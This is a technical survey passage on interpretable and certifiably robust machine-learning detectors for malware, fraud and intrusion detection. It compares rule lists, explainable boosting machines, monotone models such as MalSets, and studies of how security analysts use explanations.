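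*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests a simple test. If many standard methods perform similarly on a dataset without overfitting, the Rashomon set (the models that perform almost as well as the best one) may be large, and it is worth looking for an interpretable model in it. However, defenders have to choose the performance measure carefully. Suppose the best detector is 98% accurate on a balanced test set and the user accepts a loss of one percentage point. A detector with 94% detection and no false positives qualifies, and so does one with 100% detection and a 6% false-positive rate, but only the first would be usable on a stream of mostly benign files. A set defined by detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate could be much smaller.

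Jacobs and colleagues, who developed Trustee, disagree with Rudin about network data. They say the learning problems are so complex that replacing black boxes with readable models is "in general impractical". Part of the disagreement is about inputs, since Rudin's claim applies only to data with meaningful features, whereas many traffic models take raw packet bytes as input.

Their own results are inconclusive. The three-test tree would have scored as well as the VPN classifier, although only by reading file headers, so that dataset gave no reason to prefer the neural network.

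### Sparse trees and rule lists

A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules, each of which applies only to items that no earlier rule has matched. A hypothetical list for Windows programs might first flag any unsigned file with a section that is both writable and executable. It might then flag any remaining unsigned file that has high entropy and imports fewer than 20 functions, and label everything else benign.

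Older algorithms for trees and rules are greedy, meaning that they add whichever test helps most at that moment. They can miss a test that becomes useful only after another one, and Rudin notes that they might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. Newer algorithms search for the model f that minimises

(share of training items misclassified by f) + λ × size(f),

where size is the number of rules or leaves. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point.

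That setting would not work for rare attacks. In the card-fraud data discussed below, about 0.17% of payments are fraudulent. A list that flags nothing therefore has an error of about 0.17%, so no rule could reduce the error by a whole percentage point. The developer would have to use a much smaller λ or count each missed fraud as many errors.

Finding the best rule list is computationally hard in the worst case. The CORELS algorithm uses mathematical bounds to rule out most candidates without testing them. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, it found the best list in under a minute. That list had three rules, which used only age, sex and past offences, and its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score based on more than 130 factors. A related algorithm found the seven-leaf tree for the loan data in 8.1 seconds. These datasets have few features, so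 the times are a poor guide to how long a search over thousands of malware features would take.

### Adding one curve per feature

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses gradient boosting but restricts each tree to one feature. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, write the model as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ),

where E[y] is the predicted probability of fraud, g converts it to log-odds, β₀ is a constant and fⱼ is a function of feature j alone.

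To train an EBM, the algorithm takes a very small boosting step using only the first feature, then another using only the second, and so on through the last. It can repeat this cycle thousands of times, and because the steps are so small, the order of the features hardly matters. It then adds up all the trees for each feature to make one curve, which it stores as a lookup table. The EBM therefore has one curve per feature however many trees were trained, whereas an ordinary boosted model gets harder to read as it gains trees.

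For example, an EBM might score a €900 card payment made at 3 a.m. from a device the customer has not used before.

| Term | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Constant | −7 |
| Large amount | +1 |
| New device | +1 |
| 3 a.m. | +0.5 |
| Total | −4.5 |

A total of −4.5 corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^4.5), or about 1.1%. If the shop holds payments above 10% for review, this one goes through. An analyst can see exactly why, but the model may still be wrong. Suppose that past daytime payments had the following shares of fraud:

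| | Known device | New device |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 0.09% | 0.25% |
| Large amount | 0.25% | 50% |

Payments with only a large amount or only a new device are rarely fraudulent, but half of the payments with both are. The terms above fit the other three cells, but for a large payment from a new device they give −7 + 1 + 1 = −5, or about a 0.7% chance of fraud. Raising the term for a new device from 1 to 6 would correct this, but it would also raise the estimate for ordinary payments from new devices to 27%, and the shop would hold all of them.

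To fix this, an EBM can add functions of two features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A term of +5 for large payments from new devices, and 0 for the other three combinations, gives the right probability in every cell. The 3 a.m. payment's score rises to 0.5, a probability of about 62%, so the shop holds the payment. An analyst can read the new term as a two-by-two grid.

The software chooses which pairs of features to include, and the model stays readable if it includes only a few. A model limited to pairs would still miss a pattern that requires three features. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reports that EBMs can include terms for three features, but that the software does not plot them in its overview of the model.

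### Additive models on card fraud

Nori and colleagues used default settings to compare EBMs with other models on 284,807 card payments with 30 features. The EBM had an AUC of 0.975, against 0.981 for XGBoost, 0.979 for logistic regression and 0.950 for a random forest. LightGBM, another boosting program, scored 0.685. That is so far below XGBoost that the default settings were probably unsuitable, so the EBM's lead over LightGBM is not evidence in favour of a readable model.

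The near tie between logistic regression and XGBoost would be expected if the Rashomon set is large. But a near tie in AUC is weak evidence that two models detect equally well at a low false-positive rate. Joyce and colleagues' EMBER baseline has an AUC of 0.9949 and Anderson and Roth's has an AUC of 0.9991, yet the first misses about three times as much malware at a 1% false-positive rate, although the two were tested on different datasets.

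Liyanage and Thayasivam trained several versions of the EBM on the fraud data and reported each version's errors. The test set contained 71,202 payments, of which 123 were fraudulent. The rates below follow from their counts.

| Version | AUC | Detection rate | False alarms | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.9828 | 78.9% | 10 | 0.014% |
| Tuned to raise AUC | 0.9832 | 75.6% | 13 | 0.018% |
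| Pretrained | 0.9843 | 81.3% | 2 | 0.003% |
| Pretrained and tuned | 0.9855 | 85.4% | 3 | 0.004% |

The default EBM has a high detection rate for such a low false-positive rate, and about 91% of its alerts are correct. Tuning raised the AUC slightly but made both error rates slightly worse, with four more missed frauds and three more false alarms. Liyanage and Thayasivam don't report these counts for a black-box model, so the table doesn't show how much detection is lost by using the EBM instead.

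The two most accurate versions may be less readable. A neural network first learned a representation of the payments, and a logistic regression used it to give each payment a starting score. The EBM then learned what to add to that score. If the deployed detector includes the starting score, every decision depends partly on the neural network. Even with the default version, an analyst can read each feature's curve without knowing what the feature measures, because the dataset's publishers anonymised the features.

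### Logic explained networks on EMBER

A logic explained network is a neural network whose inputs are true-or-false statements, such as "the file has a signature". During training, penalties push the network to rely on few inputs. It then explains each decision by joining the inputs that mattered with "and", for example "has a high-entropy section, is not a library and has no debug information". The method describes a whole class by joining many such rules with "or".

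*Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* (Anthony, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the original EMBER dataset and changed how it selects the rules that describe a class. The modified version initially keeps only rules that are about as precise as the network. It then lowers and raises this precision threshold in small steps for as long as the combined rules become more accurate. This reduces the number of rules that would flag benign files.

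The training set had 600,000 files and the test set had 200,000, both from a version of the dataset with true-or-false features. The deep network and boosted trees in the table come from an earlier study cited in the paper.

| Detector | Features | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic explained network | 10 | 84.8% | 24.5% |
| Logic explained network | 100 | 93.1% | 9.0% |
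| Logic explained network | 1,000 | 91.2% | 6.5% |
| Logic explained network | all | 85.7% | 11.8% |
| Deep network | not given | 94% | 4.8% |
| Boosted trees | not given | 95.0% | 6.1% |

Anthony and colleagues' conclusion that their logic explained networks are competitive with black-box models depends on a weak baseline. Anderson and Roth's boosted trees detected 93.0% of malware at a 0.1% false-positive rate. The logic explained network with 1,000 features detected slightly less malware with 65 times as many false positives.

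Some of this gap may come from the features, because turning a file's entropy into "high" or "not high" discards information. The comparison doesn't include a black-box model trained on the same true-or-false features. An ordinary decision tree with 200 features performed about as well as the logic explained network, so the neural network's extra complexity brought little benefit.

The accuracy figures are also for the networks, not their rules. Anthony and colleagues tested the rules on only 25,000 files, with between 5 and 30 features. The complete set of rules was too complex to understand, and shorter sets were less accurate. If the network makes the decision and the rules only approximate it, the rules are closer to a post hoc explanation than to an interpretable model. A defender could deploy the rules instead, but would then get the rules' detection rate rather than the network's.

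A security expert judged all the published example rules sensible. One of them flags files that have a high-entropy section and no signature, which the expert read as a sign of packed malware. But many benign programs are packed too, so a rule can make sense to an expert and still produce many false alarms.

### Small trees for parts of the problem

Developers can also divide a difficult task among several small models. In *Robust and Explainable Divide-and-Conquer Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Zhou, Hamlen and colleagues (2026) group similar kinds of traffic and train a separate decision tree for each group. To measure similarity, they build one compression model for each kind of traffic and compress every packet's content with all of them. Packets that compress well under the same models are probably alike. Another classifier, called the distributor, sends each new packet to the right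 tree.

The method was tested on four datasets, with results averaged over ten runs. The first three datasets in the table involve attacks, while the fourth, VNAT, contains 20 kinds of ordinary application traffic. The test set was about a quarter of the data for the attack datasets and a ninth for VNAT.

| Dataset | F1, random forest | F1, XGBoost | F1, divided trees | Size of forest | Size of divided trees |
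|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.693 | 0.689 | 0.713 | 86 MB | 2.5 MB |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 0.701 | 0.691 | 0.735 | 5,258 MB | 125 MB |
| IoT | 0.859 | 0.778 | 0.860 | 47 MB | 0.2 MB |
| VNAT | 0.730 | 0.774 | 0.770 | 1,236 MB | 15 MB |

The divided trees matched or beat the random forest on every dataset. On the IoT data, the method found no useful way to divide the task and trained a single tree, which matched the forest with only about 250 nodes. Dividing the classes at random on CIC-IDS2017 gave 0.725, so the careful grouping may account for little of the improvement on that dataset.

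Many of the other trees have hundreds of thousands of nodes, too many to read, so Zhou and colleagues pruned them. On VNAT, the pruned tree had 122 nodes and performed as well as before. On CIC-IDS2017, pruning left 177 nodes and did not reduce accuracy, but F1 fell because the pruned tree no longer detected some of the rare attacks. These misses barely affect accuracy because six of the attack classes each make up at most 1% of the traffic. For a defender, missing those attacks could be the main drawback of a readable model.

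Even a small decision tree may be hard to interpret here. Its inputs are 1,500 bytes of packet content and four other packet features, so one test might be whether the 212th byte exceeds 47. An analyst could follow every step without learning what pattern the tree had detected. The results also don't include a false-positive rate.

### Thousands of hashed features

An EBM trained on EMBER2024's features would have 2,568 curves, one per feature. An analyst could still sort the contributions to one file's score and read the largest, and these values would be exact rather than estimated. This works if a few features dominate. If the verdict depends on hundreds of small contributions, the analyst can check that they add up to the score but can't give a short explanation of it.

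Hashing makes the curves less informative, because the curve for one slot can combine the effects of unrelated header entries. A developer could record which entries fell into each slot, but would not know which one caused the effect. Correlated features are also harder to interpret, because training in small steps tends to spread their effect across several curves. A shortcut that appears in ten related features might produce a modest curve for each, and none would stand out.

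Using fewer features would help more than better plots of the curves. The logic explained networks were 92.1% accurate with 100 features and 92.3% with 1,000, so the extra 900 added little for these networks. A hundred named features are still far more than a person can consider at once, and Rudin cites research suggesting a limit of about seven items. Boosted trees may get more from the other 900, especially at very low false-positive rates, where a rare combination of features can separate the last few benign files from malware.

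### Accuracy gaps on flawed datasets

A comparison on a flawed dataset can understate or overstate how much detection performance a readable model loses. Zhou and colleagues removed addresses and ports to keep models from using them as shortcuts, but they kept the time-to-live field, which reveals many of the labels in CIC-IDS2017. Small trees may have done well partly because they could use this field, and their advantage might disappear on another network.

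The error can also favour the black box. Detection by Drebin, the linear Android detector, fell by about 12 percentage points when the app store no longer revealed the labels. Suppose a team inspects its own linear model, removes every such clue and sees a similar fall. If the team then compares this model with a black box that still uses the clues, interpretability will appear to be the reason for the gap. Some or all of the gap would disappear if the team removed the clues from the black box too.

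If an interpretable model does as well as a black box or better, as the linear model did against VulDeePecker, results on that dataset do not justify using the more complex detector. If the black box does better, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may be detecting real signs of attack or making better use of artefacts in the data.

A Rashomon set, the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one, can help show whether a readable model's accuracy depends on a suspicious feature. An algorithm called TreeFARMS lists every small decision tree in this set, and it found 1,365 for one criminal-justice dataset. Rudin and colleagues suggest choosing models from such a list that fit expert knowledge. An analyst of network traffic could look for accurate trees that ignore the time-to-live field. If there are none, the readable model's accuracy depended on that field, but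 if there are many, the analyst can discard the trees that use it with almost no loss of accuracy on the test data. The algorithm takes minutes on problems of moderate size, but problems with thousands of features would be much harder.

The time-ordered Android tests by Kan and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison, because Drebin, a linear model, and its neural counterpart used the same features and apps. Drebin detected about as much malware as the neural model, with fewer false alarms.

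## Detectors with guaranteed properties and what the guarantee costs

Anyone can read the weights of Drebin, the linear Android malware detector, but attackers can still fool it. Herzog and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the model and added harmless code to malicious apps. Drebin then missed every app it had previously caught, because the negative weights of the added features outweighed the rest.

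Developers can instead leave the model complex and train it to satisfy a property for every input. An analyst may not be able to say why the detector flagged an app, but would know, for example, that adding code to the app will never make the detector stop flagging it.

### What monotonicity covers

Suppose a detector sees each app as a set S of features and gives it the score f(S). The detector is monotone if

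f(S ∪ A) ≥ f(S) for every set A of added features.

The guarantee applies the earlier definition of monotonicity to all yes-or-no features at once. It covers additions of any size, such as unused imports or code copied from a harmless app, and holds even if the attacker knows every parameter.

Monotonicity does not prevent the score from falling when an attacker removes a feature. Obfuscation often has this effect, for instance by encrypting strings that the detector would otherwise read. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that removal and obfuscation are feasible but exclude both from their tests.

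The guarantee depends on the features as well as the model. If 100 of a file's 1,000 bytes have a certain value, appending 1,000 bytes with other values cuts that value's share from 10% to 5%. A score that rises with this share would then fall, even though the attacker removed nothing. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) therefore require that no change available to the attacker can lower any feature, and that the score never falls when a feature rises. These conditions guarantee that a flagged program stays flagged under any such change.

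### Training with counterexamples

XGBoost can train monotone trees, but its method doesn't work for other properties. Chen and colleagues developed a more general method for detectors that add up the outputs of many rules. Any tree ensemble can be written this way, with one rule per leaf. In their cryptojacking example, one rule subtracts 1.99 from the score if a page doesn't use WebAssembly (a format for running code at high speed) and has at most one web worker (a background thread).

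The example has only these two features. The score should never fall as the number of web workers rises, and training enforces this in a loop:

1. **Verify.** A solver searches for two pages that are identical except that the one with more workers has the lower score. Kantchelian and colleagues' solver started from one known input, but here both pages are unknown. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the property holds for every possible page and the loop ends.
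2. **Find a counterexample.** In the example, the solver finds that a page with WebAssembly and one worker scores higher than the same page with three workers.
3. **Constrain.** The software writes the two scores as R₁ and R₂, the sums of the outputs of the rules that apply to each page. It then adds the constraint R₁ ≤ R₂, which also covers every other pair of pages to which the same rules apply.
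4. **Retrain.** The software makes one pass through the training data while enforcing the constraint, then returns to step 1.

Retraining uses gradient descent, which can't adjust a rule that switches abruptly on or off, so the software temporarily replaces each switch with a steep curve. After each update, the software moves the rule outputs to the nearest values that satisfy all the constraints. As a made-up example, if an update left R₁ at 1.2 and R₂ at 0.8, both would move to 1.0. In the published example, the detector passes the second check.

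To build a full detector, the software adds one tree at a time and runs the loop after each addition, keeping all earlier constraints. The software can fail if the constraints contradict each other, but it found a solution for all 15 detectors that Chen and colleagues trained. The median training time was 25 minutes for cryptojacking, 29 hours for Twitter spam accounts and three days for spam links, compared with one minute for ordinary XGBoost models. These detectors had at most 10 trees and 25 features, far fewer than the EMBER2024 baseline, and the solver was already the slowest part of training.

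### Stability and high confidence

Monotonicity suits features that an attacker can easily change in only one direction. Chen and colleagues examined 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum to find out what spammers can change cheaply. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for longer names, and prices rose with the number of followers. They therefore required that the spam score never rise as followers increase, so a spammer has to pay to lower it.

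Spammers can set other features, such as the share of tweets with links, to almost any value for free. Chen and colleagues call these low-cost features. The stability property limits how much changing one of them can move the score. For spam accounts the limit was 8 on the log-odds scale, which is so loose that changing one low-cost feature could still take an account from a 99.97% probability of spam down to the 50% threshold.

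The high-confidence property protects only items that the detector is almost sure about:

if p(x) ≥ δ and x′ differs from x only in low-cost features, then F(x′) ≥ 0,

where p(x) is the predicted probability that x is malicious, F is the score in log-odds, and the detector flags anything that scores at least 0. Chen and colleagues set δ to 0.98, which corresponds to a score of ln(0.98 / 0.02), or about 3.9. The property therefore holds if low-cost changes can never lower a score by more than 3.9. In the spam tests it covered an attacker who changes any one low-cost feature, but not several. It guarantees nothing for an account with a score of 3, a probability of about 95%.

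This compromise lets the detector use low-cost features in borderline cases. When Chen and colleagues removed those features from a tree ensemble for spam links, it detected 79.9% of spam. A detector that kept them and satisfied the high-confidence property detected 97.6%, at a 5.4% false-positive rate. The first detector's false-positive rate is not given, so different thresholds could explain part of the gap.

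Two further properties extend this protection. Redundancy protects against an attacker who changes several related features, such as total and daily tweets, but no other group of low-cost features. The small-neighbourhood property limits how much the score can change when every feature changes slightly.

### The price of five properties

Chen and colleagues trained a separate spam-account detector for each of the five properties and one more with all five. The test set had 4,000 accounts, about half of them spam.

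| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no guarantee | 87.0% | 2.3% |
| XGBoost, built-in monotonicity | 86.7% | 2.7% |
| Linear model with no negative weights | 70.1% | 2.4% |
| Monotonicity | 83.2% | 3.2% |
| Stability | 86.0% | 2.1% |
| High confidence | 86.1% | 2.6% |
| Redundancy | 85.5% | 3.2% |
| Small neighbourhood | 83.9% | 2.5% |
| All five | 81.6% | 2.4% |

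Chen and colleagues report that the five properties together reduce detection by 5.4%, meaning 5.4 percentage points, or about 6% of the spam that XGBoost caught. The share of spam missed rises from 13.0% to 18.4%, an increase of about two-fifths, which may matter more to a defender. False positives rise by 0.1 points, or about two accounts in this test, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

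Some of the loss comes from the training method. XGBoost's built-in constraint loses 0.3 points of detection, while the general method loses 3.8 for the same monotonicity guarantee. The detector with all five properties, including monotonicity, has a higher AUC (0.981) than the detector trained only to be monotone (0.973). Chen and colleagues attribute this to the order in which training introduced the features. The losses in the table are therefore upper limits on what each property requires.

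A stricter guarantee can reduce accuracy further. Tightening the stability limit from 8 to 4 lowered the detection rate from 86.0% to 83.5% and raised the false-positive rate from 2.1% to 3.1%. On spam links, detectors with a single guaranteed property caught 92.9% to 97.6% of spam, with false-positive rates of 2.8% to 5.4%. Ordinary XGBoost caught 99.0%, with a false-positive rate of 1.5%.

For cryptojacking, each detector with one guaranteed property matched XGBoost, with 100% detection at a 0.3% false-positive rate. Combining four properties kept detection at 100% but raised the false-positive rate to 3.2%. A scanner that checked a million mostly harmless pages would therefore raise about 32,000 false alarms instead of 3,000.

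The cryptojacking detector satisfies the high-confidence property, one of those four, without protecting any page. That property applies only from a probability of 98%, which no page can reach. The stability limit was 0.1 for each of the seven features, so no two pages' scores can differ by more than 0.7. Because some pages score below 0, none can score above 0.7, a probability of about 67%. The stability property still helps, because changing one feature cannot clear a page that scores 0.1 or more.

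### The cost for malware detectors

In 2018, Inigo Incer and colleagues trained monotone boosted trees on yes-or-no features of Windows programs. Herzog and colleagues cite a drop of about 13% in detection rate, which Incer's team considered the tradeoff for security. Herzog and colleagues don't say whether the drop is relative or in percentage points, but the difference is small at high detection rates. A detector that had caught 90% of malware would catch about 78% if the drop is relative and 77% if it is in percentage points.

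Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, most of them at Kaspersky, applied the idea to logs of what a program does as it runs in *Monotonic Models for Real-Time Dynamic Malware Detection* (2018). They replaced the network's weights with their absolute values and kept only operations that cannot lower the score when the log grows. They trained on 2.9 million logs and tested on 1.2 million. With complete logs, AUC fell from 0.999998 to 0.9938 for the best monotone version. AUC is the chance that a random malicious log outscores a random benign one, so the number of wrongly ranked pairs rose from about 2 in a million to about 6,200 in a million.

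The monotone network was much better than the ordinary one at classifying programs while they were still running. To test this, Chistyakov and colleagues took the highest score that each log reached at any point. The ordinary network's AUC was 0.51, about the same as guessing, because benign programs often looked malicious partway through. The monotone network's AUC stayed at 0.9938, since its score is always highest at the end. The researchers used only 1,000 logs and had not trained the ordinary network on partial ones.

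Some guarantees also cover deletions. A PDF is a tree of objects, and in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to keep flagging a malicious file when an attacker inserts or deletes content in a limited number of branches. Even one branch allows many attacks, because the branch for pages alone accounts for 1,195 yes-or-no features. Across three such properties, they proved that the network would still catch an average of 92.27% of the 3,416 malicious test files after any permitted change. Unlike monotonicity, this guarantee is local and does not cover files outside the test set.

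The PDF detector was 99.74% accurate with a 0.56% false-positive rate. The researchers say earlier PDF detectors had false-positive rates below 0.1%, so the guarantee may have increased false alarms more than fivefold. Even attackers who ignored the limits needed up to 21 times as many edits to evade the network.

Gimenez and colleagues tested how much the choice of features matters. They selected 40 features whose values are hard to lower without a program's source code, such as the number of sections and imported functions, and compared them with the EMBER features. They then ran eight automated attacks on 200 detected malicious programs for each model. The last column shows the share of these programs that no attack could hide.

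| Features | Model | AUC | Still detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 selected | boosted trees | 0.923 | 99.0% |
| 40 selected | monotone boosted trees | 0.762 | 100% |
| EMBER | boosted trees | 0.975 | 75.0% |
| EMBER | monotone boosted trees | 0.927 | 73.5% |

With the selected features, the guarantee lowered AUC by 16 percentage points (17% in relative terms) and stopped two more programs out of 200 from evading detection. The tests probably understate its value, because each attack had only 60 seconds and the guarantee also covers stronger attacks. With EMBER's features, monotonicity lowered AUC and gave no protection, because attackers could reduce the values of features such as byte frequencies.

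Gimenez and colleagues also prove that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one on suitably transformed features. In principle, then, a monotone design need not reduce detection. But the proof doesn't help find those features, since the transformed feature could simply be the robust detector's own classification.

### How MalSets reduces the loss

MalSets, the detector that Herzog and colleagues propose, replaces a sum with a maximum. For a malicious app that can send text messages and read contacts, a linear model might add weights of 3 and 1 to a constant of −2.5, for a score of 1.5. Five harmless features, each with a weight of −1, would lower the score to −3.5, and the app would evade detection.

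MalSets converts each feature into a list of non-negative numbers and keeps the largest value in each position. With lists of two numbers, the calculation might look like this:

| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | 3 | 0 |
| Reads contacts | 1 | 2 |
| Each of five harmless features | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum before the attack | 3 | 2 |
| Maximum after the attack | 3 | 2 |

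With weights of 1 and 0.5 and the same constant, the score is 3 + 1 − 2.5 = 1.5 both before and after. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but cannot lower it.

The weights must also be non-negative. If the second weight were −0.5 and the constant −1.5, the original app would score 3 − 1 − 1.5 = 0.5. Adding a feature with the values 0 and 4 would raise the second maximum and reduce the score to −0.5. Herzog and colleagues found that when they took maxima without constraining the weights, the strongest attack still succeeded more than 96% of the time.

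The real detector uses a language model's text encoder to turn each feature's name into 3,072 numbers, and a small neural network reduces these to 200. The detector can therefore use feature names that first appear after training. Only its final weights have to be non-negative, whereas a conventional monotone network needs non-negative weights in every layer.

Herzog and colleagues trained the detectors on Google Play apps from 2021, updated them each month with 400 new labels, and tested them from July 2022 to December 2024. About a tenth of the apps were malicious. The attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps. The table gives the F1 scores of the ordinary and monotone versions of four designs.

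| Design | Ordinary | Ordinary, attacked | Monotone, attacked or not | Loss without attack | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (Drebin) | 0.305 | 0 | 0.236 | 0.069 | 23% |
| Boosted trees | 0.381 | 0 | 0.239 | 0.142 | 37% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 0.375 | 0 | 0.131 | 0.244 | 65% |
| MalSets | 0.481 | 0.023 | 0.384 | 0.097 | 20% |

MalSets is by far the best of the monotone detectors, and without an attack it outscored ten of the twelve existing detectors in the study. The claim that it combines robustness with state-of-the-art performance is too strong, because the other two scored higher, at 0.436 and 0.396, and so did its own unconstrained version. Its relative loss is the smallest in the table, but the linear model lost less in absolute terms.

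Any monotone detector must score a harmless app at least as high as a malicious one if the harmless app contains all the malicious app's features. A real messaging app may send texts and read contacts, as the malware in the example does, along with much else. Herzog and colleagues report that this overlap affects 32% of malware when a detector uses 10,000 features, but only 3% when it uses every feature name. That helps explain why more features reduce the loss. The text encoder may be less important, because a version with a fixed list of 100,000 features and no encoder scored 0.405, higher than MalSets itself.

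The same study included a large-spread forest, the type of ensemble whose restricted thresholds make it fast to verify. It had only 11 trees because they could not share yes-or-no features. The forest scored 0.242, against 0.383 for an ordinary random forest, and the strongest attack evaded it every time. Its guarantee covers only small changes, but this attacker could add up to 100 pieces of code to each app.

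Whether MalSets' guarantee is worth the lost detection depends on how often attackers adapt and how quickly the defender responds. In another test, the attacker modified every malicious app, and the modified apps could be included in the monthly retraining data. The unconstrained version recovered to 0.367, close to MalSets' 0.384, but reached only 0.303 when the attacker also kept the apps from being selected for labelling. A defender who retrains every month and sees few such attacks would probably catch more malware without the guarantee.

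The evidence also comes from one dataset and one app store. F1 doesn't show how the loss divides between missed malware and false alarms. Windows detectors would be harder to protect because they also use features such as byte frequencies, which can fall when an attacker adds content. Herzog and colleagues say that MalSets is robust to the removal of benign features, but monotonicity doesn't imply this, because removing a benign feature that supplied one of the maxima could lower the score.

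### What a guarantee explains

Monotonicity makes some explanations much easier to check. For an ordinary tree ensemble, deciding whether a few features are a sufficient reason for an alert can take an impractical amount of computation. If the score never falls when any feature rises, one calculation is enough. The features are a sufficient reason if the detector still flags the item when every other feature is set to its lowest value. In the MalSets example, sending text messages is a sufficient reason because it gives 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 on its own, while reading contacts is not, because it gives 1 + 1 − 2.5 = −0.5. This shortcut doesn't work for the spam-account detector, which is monotone in only six of its 15 features.

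A monotone score for a running program also shows when the evidence became strong enough to flag it. Chistyakov and colleagues describe ransomware that crossed the threshold after about 350 events, early enough to save the remaining files. In another case, the score jumped when a program started PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, with a long encoded command. The developers selected these examples, but an analyst could find the line where the score crossed the threshold in any flagged log.

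A proof that a detector is monotone does not show whether it has learned a real sign of attack. Monotonicity does exclude spurious correlations that count towards "benign". Drebin treated the address play.google.com as evidence that an app was harmless, which a monotone detector could not do. But a monotone detector trained on the same apps could treat the address of a Chinese app store as evidence of malware. It would then flag harmless apps from that store, even though the proof of monotonicity was correct.

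The choice of property can introduce the same problem. For spam links, Chen and colleagues chose the direction of seven monotone features based on their distributions in the dataset. At least one of these choices had a plausible reason behind it, since spammers reuse the same servers and so their links belong to larger networks of redirects. Without such a reason, a pattern created by how the data was collected could become a rule that the detector must follow for every input.

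## How analysts, organisations and the law use explanations

Explanations and readable models are meant to help people decide whether an alert is a real attack. A proof that a detector is monotone is of little help to an analyst making that decision. In most studies, researchers ask security staff whether they like or trust an explanation, but far fewer studies measure whether it improves their decisions.

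### What happens to an alert

Many organisations run or hire a security operations centre, a team that monitors their networks and investigates alarms. Software collects logs and alerts from many tools and raises an alarm when they match a rule or a model's score passes a threshold. An analyst then triages the alarm, deciding whether to dismiss it or act on it. To decide, the analyst usually has to find out what the affected computer is for, who uses it and whether the activity is normal there.

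Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven centres, mostly in the UK. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. Many false alarms are what the interviewees call benign triggers, meaning that the tool correctly found the pattern it was looking for but the activity was legitimate. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also the name of a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack.

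That rule is easy to read, and an analyst can see exactly which words matched. But to dismiss the alarm, the analyst has to know what the customer sells, and an explanation of the detector's decision would not include that.

Different people ask different questions about the same decision. Suppose a bank's fraud detector blocks a payment. The analyst needs to know whether the payment is fraudulent, so evidence about the customer's recent travel may be more useful than a list of feature weights. The engineer who maintains the model needs to know what it has learned, so they look for patterns across thousands of decisions. The customer wants to know why the bank blocked the payment and how to get it released. A full account of the model would suit the engineer, but giving it to customers would also help a fraudster posing as one.

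### What practitioners say they want

*Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 18 practitioners, including analysts, engineers, researchers and managers. Ten wanted explanations to check whether a model was correct, and nine wanted them to understand the security event. Several thought a confidence score would help them check the model, but nobody mentioned it for understanding the event. One manager compared a machine-learning alert to a car's check-engine light, which shows that something is wrong but not what to do about it.

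The interviewer described four types of explanation. The table shows how many of the 18 interviewees thought each would help and how many had already come across something similar.

| Explanation | Expected it to help | Had encountered it |
|---|---|---|
| Most important features | 15 | 3 |
| Similar past examples | 16 | 3 |
| The item's relevant history | 16 | 4 |
| Confidence score | 14 | 7 |

Most of this approval was therefore for tools the participants had never used. Some also worried that explanations would create more work, or that a wrong explanation would lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack.

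Interview participants generally found rules clearer than machine-learning models, but complex rules written by someone else could be just as hard to debug. The same manager said his staff often had to find a rule's author and ask what it meant. Practitioners interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues had similar complaints about commercial intrusion detectors that kept their rules secret. Only two of the 20 people in that survey used machine-learning tools, so much of the frustration with "black boxes" concerned proprietary software in general.

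In *Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Durojaye and Naiseh asked nine specialists to rate an intrusion detector that came with LIME explanations. Just over half considered it reliable and a third were unsure. These ratings measure stated trust, and most of the panel were academics and machine-learning engineers rather than people whose job is to triage alerts.

An explanation can also match what analysts ask for but reveal little about the event. In the study by Kalakoti and colleagues, three of the five features that analysts considered important are outputs of a clustering program, such as how closely a group of alerts resembles earlier ones. Knowing that an alert is unusual helps an analyst decide what to examine first, but it doesn't show what the attacker did.

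### Right answers with wrong reasons

Analysts often can't explain their own decisions either. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at one European operations centre six of its past cases. The analysts had 30 minutes to label each case a true or false alarm and write down why. They could use their normal tools but not AI assistance.

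| Outcome | Decisions (of 72) |
|---|---|
| Correct label, correct explanation | 22 |
| Correct label, wrong or vague explanation | 35 |
| Correct label, no explanation | 3 |
| Wrong or missing label | 12 |

The analysts labelled 83% of cases correctly but fully explained only 31%. In one case involving a developer's ordinary network traffic, 11 of the 12 analysts chose the right label but only one gave the right reason. Several participants complained of missing information that was available in the logs or the list of company devices. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted who would explain a case well.

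Always answering "false alarm" would have scored 67%, because the researchers labelled four of the six cases false alarms, so the 83% is less impressive than it looks. The correct label for one case is also unclear, since it appears as a false alarm in the list of cases and as a true alarm in a footnote. The study is small and covers a single centre.

Moosmann and colleagues conclude that analysts need tools that help them understand their decisions. The study didn't test such a tool, so it cannot show that a machine-generated explanation would have helped.

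### Experiments that measure decisions

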